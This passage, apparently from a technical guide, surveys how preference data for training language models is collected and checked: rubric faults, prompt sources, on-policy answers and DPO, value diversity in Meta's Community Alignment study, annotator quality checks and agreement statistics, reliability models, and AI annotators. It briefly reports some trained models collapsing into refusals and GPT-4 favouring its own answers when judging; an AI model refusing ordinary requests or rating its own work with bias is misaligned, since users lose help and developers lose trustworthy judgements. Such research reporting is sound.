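Four votes out of five give a score of (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. A rubric is weighted backwards if the criteria with the largest weights tend to have the lowest scores, as in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics. However, GPT-5.5 played the expert personas on the panel, so the result shows that the rubric writers disagreed with a model about what mattered, and the writers may have been right.

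Bad weighting is one of nine rubric faults that Aich and colleagues list. In the landlord rubric, "gives clear advice" would be too subjective, "mentions dated photographs" and "mentions pictures with dates" would count the same merit twice, and "uses the word 'evidence'" would reward a response just for containing a word. The researchers planted eight of the faults in good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric, if any. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified 75 per cent of the planted faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which a real project would not have.

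## Choosing the prompts and the responses to be judged

Annotators can express only the preferences that the prompts and candidate responses allow. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four candidate responses offer secular comfort. An annotator who wanted the model to mention faith still has to pick one of the four, so the dataset records a preference for secular comfort. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, uses this example to show how a set of candidates can hide what people want. Annotators also can't show how a model should talk about grief if no prompt brings it up.

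### Where prompts come from

Annotators can write the prompts themselves, as they did for PRISM. They raise subjects that researchers would not think of, and know what they wanted from the answer. But usually only one person judges the responses to each prompt, which is why PRISM could not separate differences in taste from differences in subject.

Lambert raises the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, an open question he credits to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers. People may reward a model for agreeing with them, which is a reason to separate the two jobs. However, separating them makes it hard to collect conversations, because the writer can't continue until someone else has chosen an answer.

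Real users' prompts show what people ask outside research studies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, whose users had agreed to very different terms. The researchers removed prompts that looked unsafe, which protected annotators but means that a model can learn little from the dataset about which requests to refuse. They also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in each conversation with replies from other models, so a user's follow-up question may refer to something that the new reply doesn't contain.

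Prompts designed in advance let many people judge the same material. For Community Alignment, Meta's researchers had a Llama model draft prompts about writing, travel, careers and other everyday uses, and professional translators turned the 1,146 English prompts into the other languages. Annotators also wrote their own prompts. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same responses. But the instructions for drafting prompts ruled out politics, health, human rights and some other subjects, so the shared prompts leave out many of the questions on which people's values differ most.

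A project can also design prompts around a single criterion. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), a model writes realistic requests to which the criterion might apply. One AI judge scores the answers using the criterion, another scores them without it, and the developers drop prompts for which the criterion makes no real difference. For example, the criterion "Admits that the law varies by country" would matter for the tenant's question about a deposit but not for a birthday poem.

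### Balancing topic, language and difficulty

A random sample of chat logs consists mostly of the most common kinds of request. Stratified sampling avoids this by sorting prompts into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. Wang and colleagues sampled WildChat by topic and complexity, and ShareGPT by language. In their finished dataset, 46 per cent of the comparisons are general, 22 per cent involve code, 20 per cent are multilingual and 12 per cent concern science, engineering or mathematics.

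The multilingual part follows the mix of languages in ShareGPT. Chinese makes up 30 per cent and Korean 10 per cent, while Hindi and Arabic are missing. The mix reflects who shared ChatGPT conversations before April 2023, and is a poor guide to who uses language models now. Translating designed prompts gives every language the same questions, but those questions may reflect one country's concerns. For this reason, Meta's researchers left some prompts untranslated, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

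Difficulty determines how much annotators can tell the developer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that one of two independent answers is right and the other wrong is:

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two independently sampled answers is right is 50 per cent when p is 0.5, but less than 10 per cent when p is 0.95 or 0.05. On very easy or very hard questions, annotators mostly compare two right answers or two wrong ones, and may choose by style. A small pilot can estimate p before the project pays for thousands of labels.

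Preferences clustered near a tie in the multilingual part of NVIDIA's dataset but were stronger in the other parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts, which were older and came from ShareGPT, were easier, or that the separate company that supplied the multilingual annotators encouraged more cautious judgements. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but produced strong preferences, which somewhat supports the second explanation, although coding questions may have been harder.

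### Answers from the model in training

Developers are usually advised to take candidate responses from the model they are about to train, or from a closely related one. Researchers call such responses on-policy. Annotators then judge the mistakes that this model makes, and the reward model learns from the kind of text it will have to score during reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built on a different model family from the model being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts, could do well on a benchmark and at picking the best of several answers but still lagged when used for reinforcement learning. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. As indirect evidence, he also notes that successful projects kept returning to annotators as the model changed. Llama 2, for example, collected preferences in 14 stages.

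The source of the answers also matters for reasons specific to DPO. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, in an idealised setting, training does not push the model towards a good answer that is missing from the comparisons. This holds less strictly for real models, because training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

Adding an excellent answer from elsewhere may not help either. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, argues that DPO cannot teach a model answers it would never have given. In the earlier example, DPO aimed to raise the odds of A over B about 3,000-fold. Suppose A is instead a short reply that the model would have given once in a billion attempts. If training reaches that target and B's probability stays the same, the model will give A about three times in a million attempts, so users will almost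 never see it.

The advice has exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train each of three models on either its own answers or a varied set from other models. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses an AI judge and corrects for length.

| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on outside answers |
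|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Order mattered as well. After a first round of training on outside answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own answers but only 3.0 from training on more outside answers. Sun and colleagues explain that a weak model rarely produces a good answer, so it first needs to see varied examples of better and worse answers. When they replaced the outside set with answers from Llama 3, which were better but less varied, Zephyr's gain from the first round fell from 12.7 to 5.4 points.

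One proposed test, which needs few resources, is to compare the model's own answers with those from outside sources and train on whichever set is preferred more often. This picked the better set for eight of the nine starting points in the main experiment. But a reward model supplied all the preferences, and people might not favor the same differences.

Pan and colleagues, who also used a reward model to judge quality, found that the quality of the preferred answer mattered much more than that of the rejected one. When the rejected answer was always the worst available, improving the preferred answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected answer while keeping the best one as preferred moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. Making 10 per cent of the data on-policy, by using the model's own answers as the rejected ones, raised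 the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but by only 1.9 points when they were poor.

These results support pairing a good answer with one that contains the model's own mistakes, as happens when someone corrects a model's draft. They are evidence against making annotators choose between two bad answers.

### What 15,000 people chose

Drawing several answers from a model helps only if they differ in ways that matter to people. Meta's researchers examined two broad differences in values, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

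- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority. Secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security. Self-expression values stress tolerance, equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced and one was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the traditional or survival answer scored 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's position on each scale was their average score.

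People varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries differed little from one another. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

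The researchers report that the English answers matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores. For this figure, they took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The result does not mean people would reject 59 per cent of the models' answers.

The figure is also less reliable than one would expect from such a large survey. The main analysis excluded every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which made up 61 per cent of choices in the United States and 35 per cent in India. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales. If the ordinary answer was equally popular across all prompts, the analysis used only five or six choices from the typical American, or fewer than three per scale.

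Someone with no leaning who picks at random three times from scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 will average 0.5 or higher 63 per cent of the time. On two such scales, they will average 0.5 or higher on both 40 per cent of the time (0.63 × 0.63). This is close to the reported 41 per cent, though perhaps by coincidence, because the models' lowest scores need not lie at the midpoint and people elsewhere had more choices counted. Still, the reported figure alone cannot show how many people hold settled values that the models neglect. The researchers could test whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

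### Asking one model for four different answers

Counting the values expressed in the models' answers avoids this problem. Meta's researchers drew sets of four answers and measured coverage, the share of sets with at least one answer that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, coverage was 15 per cent for traditional values and 30 per cent for survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably increase coverage. It can change the wording of the answers without changing the values they express.

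If every prompt were alike and each answer had the same chance p of being traditional, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

This gives a p of about 4 per cent. Reaching 60 per cent coverage would take about 23 independent answers, far more than anyone would ask an annotator to read. For survival values, p is about 8.5 per cent, and reaching 53 per cent coverage would take nine answers. But p varies between prompts. If a model always gave a traditional answer to 15 per cent of prompts and never to the others, coverage would stay at 15 per cent however many answers it produced.

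The researchers addressed this with negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four in one go, it can make each answer differ from the earlier ones. When GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every answer began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question. The varied set included an offer to talk, a suggestion to spend five minutes on the task and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

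With this method, mean coverage rose from 15 to 60 per cent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 per cent for survival values, although the request did not mention either.

### What models learn from the varied answers

The researchers next tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn a preference. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to opening prompts from PRISM: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o replaced the human annotators and always picked the answer that best expressed a chosen value.

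They used each set in four ways. In the first, they showed a model ten prompts with their preferred answers, without training it. In the second, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. In the other two, they followed that training with either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the same judge found that the adapted 8-billion-parameter Llama expressed the value better than the original did. A score of 50 per cent means no change.

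| Method | Traditional (one model / 21 models / varied) | Survival (one model / 21 models / varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 49% / 51% / 53% | 40% / 49% / 43% |
| Imitation | 50% / 56% / 70% | 47% / 61% / 74% |
| DPO | 49% / 56% / 81% | 51% / 62% / 81% |
| GRPO | 51% / 58% / 83% | 49% / 65% / 80% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama learned almost nothing about either value from one model's independent answers. With the 21 models' answers, GRPO reached 65 per cent for survival values, so the paper goes too far in saying that all four methods failed there too. Varied answers from one model still did much better in every row that involved training. Even with these answers, the ten examples left the model worse than the original at expressing survival values.

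DPO gives the fairest comparison because it used the same setting for all the results in the table. For GRPO, the researchers had to adjust the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with weak penalties some models trained on ordinary answers collapsed into refusals or replied "no" to almost everything. For survival values, the final penalty was four times as strong for ordinary answers as for varied ones, which could explain part of the gap.

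The judge agreed with hand-made labels 86 per cent of the time on the traditional scale and 78 per cent on the survival scale. The researchers argue that its errors matter little, because the same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. That is a fair defence for testing whether a model can learn some consistent preference from these candidates. But human annotators are less consistent and also care about accuracy, tone and length, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn from their choices.

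### The Community Alignment dataset

To build the dataset, Meta hired 3,603 people who were not among the survey's 15,000 participants, recruiting them in the same five countries through a data-labelling company. They supplied 233,319 comparisons in 2025, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four answers each time, following their own opinions. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Annotators also explained their choice for 44 per cent of comparisons.

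In the first turn, three of the four answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four were varied. Including an ordinary answer is a useful safeguard because deliberately varied ones can be less natural. In the survey, Americans chose the ordinary answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Many of them may have found it more useful or better written, regardless of its values.

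Strong contrasts between responses can also create preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people's settled views from preferences they construct on the spot from whatever stands out. If one answer about procrastination mentions duty and another mentions self-care, an annotator may choose on that basis without having cared about either before. The model also limits the choice, since the "diverse values" it produces may omit or stereotype views that were rare in its training data.

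The method suits questions with several reasonable answers. If someone asks for the correct dose of a medicine, four deliberately different answers would include at least three wrong or badly worded ones. Varied answers may also be unlike those the model would usually give unprompted, which brings back the problem with DPO. Generating them with the model being trained at least keeps the style close to its own.

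*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related method, verbalised sampling, in which a model lists several answers with an estimated probability for each and a program draws from the list. *PLURAL* (2026) starts from people's answers to a values survey and has a model turn them into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. This is a cheap way to include many countries, but the people never see the responses they are supposed to prefer. There is also reason for caution because, in Meta's survey, the two value scales that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them for everyday chatbot prompts.

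Newer models have replaced the 21 in Meta's study, but models' answers still tend to be alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu that traced the loss of variety to DPO and found that imitation preserved variety. After preference training, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. Some of this uniformity is desirable because the questions have correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the loss of variety to annotators' preference for familiar text. If that is right, the problem can reinforce itself, because people choose the most familiar candidate, training makes such answers more common, and the next annotators have less variety to choose from.

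No one appears to have independently tested Meta's results. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) cites Community Alignment as showing why varied candidates matter, but does not replicate its findings. Meta's researchers regard their evidence for the remedy as weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they measured only two dimensions of values. A better test would randomly assign annotators to see either ordinary or varied answers to the same prompts, then train a model on each group's choices. New participants, whose preferences had been measured separately, would then judge both models without knowing which was which.

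## Checking label quality and using AI models as annotators

Two annotators may choose different responses because one misread the question or because they have different preferences. Quality checks should catch misreadings, but many also penalise differences in preference.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reread part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to find out why some labels were unreliable. Only 2 per cent of the items with low agreement were labelling mistakes. In 37 per cent, people had different thresholds for what was good enough, and in 29 per cent they used different criteria, such as whether a quick answer is better than a follow-up question. Another 28 per cent were largely matters of taste, such as which sights to recommend in San Diego. This suggests that a project that deletes contested items will mostly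 remove differences of opinion. The 2 per cent is not the error rate of the whole dataset, because careful readers tend to agree about obvious mistakes, so items with such mistakes tend not to be in the low-agreement group.

### Seven checks

Projects combine some or all of these checks, roughly in this order:

| Check | How it works | When it punishes honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot round | Several people label the same small batch, and the makers read the disagreements | The makers add a rule that settles a real difference of opinion |
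| Training | Annotators label practice items and see the expected answers | The answers teach the makers' taste as well as the rules |
| Gold items | The makers mix in test items whose labels they fixed in advance | Careful people would dispute the fixed label |
| Attention checks | An item contains an instruction such as "choose B here" | Rarely, though tired people and slow readers can fail |
| Repeated items | The same person judges an item again later, with the responses swapped | The responses are almost equally good, or the person has changed their mind |
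| Review | A second person checks a sample of the work | The reviewer's opinion replaces the annotator's |
| Removal | The project drops people who fail too many checks | The failures come mainly from one group or one subject |

A pilot can show that the instructions are at fault before the full dataset is labelled. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) clarified a vague codebook (a set of written rules for labelling texts), and agreement rose substantially. But people who discuss hard cases during a pilot can reach an understanding that isn't in the written instructions, so Nakamura and colleagues didn't let their coders discuss anything. A project that does hold discussions can test its final instructions on new people who weren't part of those discussions.

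Training can also screen annotators. For HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators took a course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join.

A small set of gold items is an unreliable test of annotators. If a project removes anyone who gets fewer than 8 out of 10 right, it will remove about 18 per cent of annotators who are right 85 per cent of the time and keep about 17 per cent of those who are right only 60 per cent of the time. Adding more items helps only if their labels are beyond dispute. If the fixed label for the 1,200-calorie diet plan is "harmless", an annotator who sees a danger in it loses marks for saying so. A project that collects opinions should use gold items with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a sensible reply and a reply to some other question. It should also let annotators challenge the fixed labels, since several challenges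 to one item usually mean the item is bad.

Repeated items can be used to check annotators without a fixed correct answer, so they are often fairer for questions of opinion. But people often reverse slight preferences, so a project should count only reversals of strong ones.

Removing annotators is the most serious step. The project should set the rule for removal before it sees anyone's results, rely on more than one check, and review who would be removed before acting. It should also pay anyone it removes for the work they have already done.

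### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items that two people label the same way. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance, using the formula given earlier. Chance agreement is the product of the rates at which the two annotators use each label, summed over all labels.

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of responses and agree on 70. Kappa depends on how often they choose A:

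| | Each chooses A half the time | Each chooses A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 35 pairs | 65 pairs |
| Both choose B | 35 pairs | 5 pairs |
| They disagree | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Kappa | (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 | (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.06 |

Two annotators each choose A on 80 of 100 pairs. They both choose B on only 5 pairs, and chance alone would produce 4, so one annotator's choice of B is little help in predicting the other's.

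For comparisons, however, kappa also depends on which response the makers call A. If A always comes from a new model and B from an old one, two people who usually prefer the new model could have a kappa of only 0.06. If the makers shuffle the responses so that each model supplies A half the time, the same judgements give a kappa of about 0.40. A kappa for comparisons is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the order of the responses.

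Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators, and not everyone has to label every item:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

In the example, alpha is 0.40 and 0.07, almost the same as kappa. The two measures differ more when annotators choose A at different rates. If one person chooses A for 65 pairs and the other chooses it for 35, and they still agree on 70, kappa rises to 0.45 while alpha stays at 0.40. Kappa rises because people with opposite leanings would agree less often by chance, but a project would be unlikely to see those leanings as an improvement.

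Both measures have versions for ordered scales that count large gaps between ratings more heavily. With quadratic weights, for example, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. None of these measures can detect an error that most annotators share.

### HelpSteer3: an expert pipeline

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, combined strict recruitment with heavy filtering. Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for Wang and colleagues. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part.

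Three to five people judged each comparison independently. They rated the responses on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), or marked both as invalid. They explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use AI tools.

The researchers dropped a comparison if even one annotator had marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three judgements closest to each other, and discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. The label was the rounded average of the three. Suppose five people answer −2, +1, +1, +2 and +3. The closest three are +1, +1 and +2, so the label is +1 and leaves out the judgement of the person who clearly preferred response 1.

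The weighted kappa was 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to this filtering. Such filtering raises agreement even if the labels are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three always match, so keeping the closest three judgements would give a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, and some comparisons had only three judgements to begin with. Still, the 0.89 covers only the labels kept after filtering, and the experts probably agreed less before it.

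The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B on different parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a reward model rates a correct answer above a flawed one. They also used some of the reward models to train a language model, which they tested on Arena Hard, where an AI judge evaluates responses to 500 difficult prompts.

| Training data for the reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Language model's Arena Hard score |
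|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5% | 68.9% | Not tested |
| HelpSteer2, the previous dataset | 77.3% | 68.6% | Not tested |

The best reward models beat earlier published scores by about 10 points, but each was trained on a part of the dataset that happened to suit one benchmark. Training on the whole dataset, which is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2, raised scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points over training on HelpSteer2. The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weaker of the two language models, though both reward models improved on the 62.4 that the language model scored before this training.

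Annotators agreed more on the code labels than on any other part of the dataset, with a kappa of 0.897. Yet a reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8 per cent on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would score 50. Wang and colleagues suspect the score was low because the guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark measures only correctness.

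### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Some annotators are better than others, but ordinary training ignores who supplied each label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population.

Dawid and Skene published a well-known alternative in 1979 that needs no gold items but does need several people to label the same items. The method estimates the correct labels from the votes, uses them to estimate each person's error rates, and then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate people. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

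Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid that requirement by estimating reliability while the model trains. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

probability of the label = β × the model's probability for it + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible labels, and β is the annotator's estimated reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three possible labels and the model gives a 5 per cent probability to the one the annotator chose. If β is 0.9, the label has about 57 per cent of its normal influence on the model. If β is 0.1, it has less than 2 per cent. Training adjusts β along with the model, so annotators whose labels rarely fit the pattern the model is learning lose influence.

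The researchers tested this on four text-classification datasets with real annotators. On the three where annotator quality varied widely, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. With one label per comment, it raised a small model's accuracy at recognising personal attacks on Wikipedia from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent when training on correct labels. On the fourth, where trained raters were of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

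The large gains come from a deliberately difficult test. For each dataset, the researchers combined the annotators who agreed most with the correct labels and those who agreed least, so half the pool labeled very poorly. A project that has already screened its annotators can probably expect smaller gains. The researchers also tested only models of at most 780 million parameters, and only on tasks with a fixed set of labels.

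When annotators choose between two options, random guesses are hard to tell from real judgements because they are right half the time. In one two-option simulation, REALM gave an annotator who was right 90 per cent of the time an estimated reliability of just 0.28. It still ranked the annotators correctly, so its estimates are better for ranking annotators than for deciding whom to dismiss.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference data in which annotators can favour either response or call a tie. It estimates each annotator's reliability, then drops comparisons whose most likely label is a tie and gives the others more weight when reliable annotators agree. With the simplest setting, a three-to-two split among five equally reliable annotators gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with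 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so a contested comparison that isn't dropped still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, using reliability-based labels and weights raised a Llama model's score after DPO from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on Arena Hard. A Qwen model's Arena Hard score fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1. The share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12 to 29 per cent, so removing doubtful comparisons may account for much of the benefit. The weights alone gave almost no improvement.

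The lowest reliability scores mostly went to people who had labelled very few items, so a low score can simply mean too little data. The HelpSteer2 dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list instead. The scores still improved in most tests, but we cannot tell from them which people were reliable.

Both methods assume that each item has one best answer. That is reasonable for deciding whether a comment is a personal attack under a written definition. But if 30 of 100 annotators consistently see a danger in the diet plan and similar advice, the methods may rate them as unreliable for holding a minority view. The project's makers have to decide whether to keep that disagreement, since they can't settle the question by estimating reliability.

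### Searching for bad labels with a model

A model can also look for suspicious labels in a finished dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. For each comparison, a program found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. A Qwen model then estimated how likely the recorded choice was, first without seeing any other comparison and then after seeing each of the similar ones with its label.

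Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a 60 per cent chance, but only 20 per cent when its input includes another annotator's choice of the opposite kind of answer to a similar question. That drop suggests the two labels conflict. A large rise can also be suspicious, because it often means the model initially gave the recorded choice a very low chance. The researchers flagged the 8,500 most extreme comparisons, about 5 per cent of the data. Scoring the whole dataset took less than ten hours on one data-centre processor.

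Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each flagged comparison against the neighbour that contradicted it most. It found a contradiction in 41 per cent of these pairs and judged 3,873 records to be flawed. These ranged from evasive answers to cases where the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. No person relabelled the records, so the count relies on one model's judgement.

The researchers had three models do this job on the separate test data. Their verdicts all matched on only 48 per cent of the pairs. Gemini flagged 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38 of them. Requiring all three to agree would probably have greatly reduced the number of errors flagged in the training data.

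Gemini rejected the labels on 32.4 per cent of the comparisons the search flagged, against 14.9 per cent of random ones. But if Gemini's standard is right, the whole dataset could contain about 24,000 bad labels, and the search found only a fraction of them. Some of the labels Gemini rejected may not be mistakes. Bai and colleagues did not define "harmful", so two annotators could both follow their instructions and still make opposite choices in similar conversations.

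Repairing the flawed records raised a DPO-trained model's accuracy on the original test labels from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent. Deleting every flagged comparison except those with unusual prompts, without using Gemini, raised it to 68.79 per cent. Each version had only one full training run, so these differences are too small to show which approach is better. The search is more useful for choosing which labels people should reread.

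### AI models as annotators

Cost is a major reason for using AI feedback. Another, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), is that people struggle to judge the work of systems that are better than they are at a task.

Recent models can match careful people on some labelling tasks. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts, and so did 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less often. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the researchers.

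A written codebook covered every one of these tasks, so the results are best evidence for applying a standard. Comparisons of open-ended answers are closer to most preference data. For a Chinese dataset, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students and six models judge the same 300 pairs of answers:

| Who judged | Range of agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% |
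| Two models | 90–96% |

Newer models have replaced all six. The models may have agreed so often because they were more accurate than the students, or because they shared the same biases. Part of the agreement comes from the procedure, because the researchers had each model judge every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged its scores. In any case, five models that nearly always agree provide less independent evidence than five people.

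AI labels have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favoured its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, and that OpenAI's terms could limit commercial use of its labels. Yeh and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 chose each of two very similar answers about half the time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training on the labelling model's probability for each option, instead of a single choice, can preserve that uncertainty.

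According to the same book, AI feedback is better suited to well-defined tasks, and human feedback is better for values and subjective context. That is a sensible starting point, but a project also has to choose which items people should check. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample themselves, test whether the models can apply the codebook, and then review the texts on which the models disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also combines human and AI feedback, using human-verified labels to guide AI annotation.

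Suppose a project has 100,000 comparisons. At a dollar per judgement, three human judgements of each would cost $300,000. At less than a cent per label, three models could judge each comparison with the responses in both orders for under $6,000 in total. If the models disagree on 10 per cent of comparisons, sending these to three people adds $30,000. The project should spend another $6,000 on three human judgements of each of 2,000 random comparisons on which the models agree, because the models may all make the same mistake. The total is under $42,000, about a seventh of the cost of using only human judgements.

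### Asking a model to answer as a particular group

Some projects try to replace missing annotators by telling a model to answer as, for example, a Black woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models used a five-point scale to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and the study compared their ratings with those of real people in each group.

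Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile to models trained to follow instructions made little difference on average, but it moved their ratings closer to those of some groups and further from those of others. When these models rated offensiveness, asking them to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings about 0.3 of a step further from those of real Black annotators. Asking them to answer as a Black woman moved their ratings about 0.35 of a step further from those of real Black women.

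The models tended to exaggerate differences between groups or invent them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were some of the shifts:

| Group and task | Real difference from the average annotator | Change when the model received the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

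Larger models were no better at using the profiles. Models without instruction training matched every group more closely when given a profile, but they were less accurate to begin with. All three tasks were in English, and the study did not include the leading commercial models. Even so, Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile is no substitute for recruiting people from the group.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

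A project may also collect AI labels without knowing it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had.

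These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, so they don't show how many workers use AI. The survey cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. The true rate could be higher, since some people won't admit it, and it probably varies widely between tasks. Nobody had asked the 155 researchers not to use AI to answer the survey, and nine said they had used it to fill in parts.

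The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64 per cent of the 44 researchers. Some noticed very similar answers from several workers. Only five used detection software, which is much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or when a person and a model write it together. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible.

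Even a fairly good detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 34 per cent of 1,000 answers come from AI, it flags 272 AI answers and 33 human ones, so about one accusation in nine is false. If only 5 per cent come from AI, it flags 40 AI answers and about 48 human ones, so most accusations are false.

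Simple comparisons are even harder to police, because an annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice with one click. Doing this may even raise the annotator's scores on ordinary quality checks, since a chatbot can pass many gold items and attention checks, and two annotators who use the same one will tend to agree.

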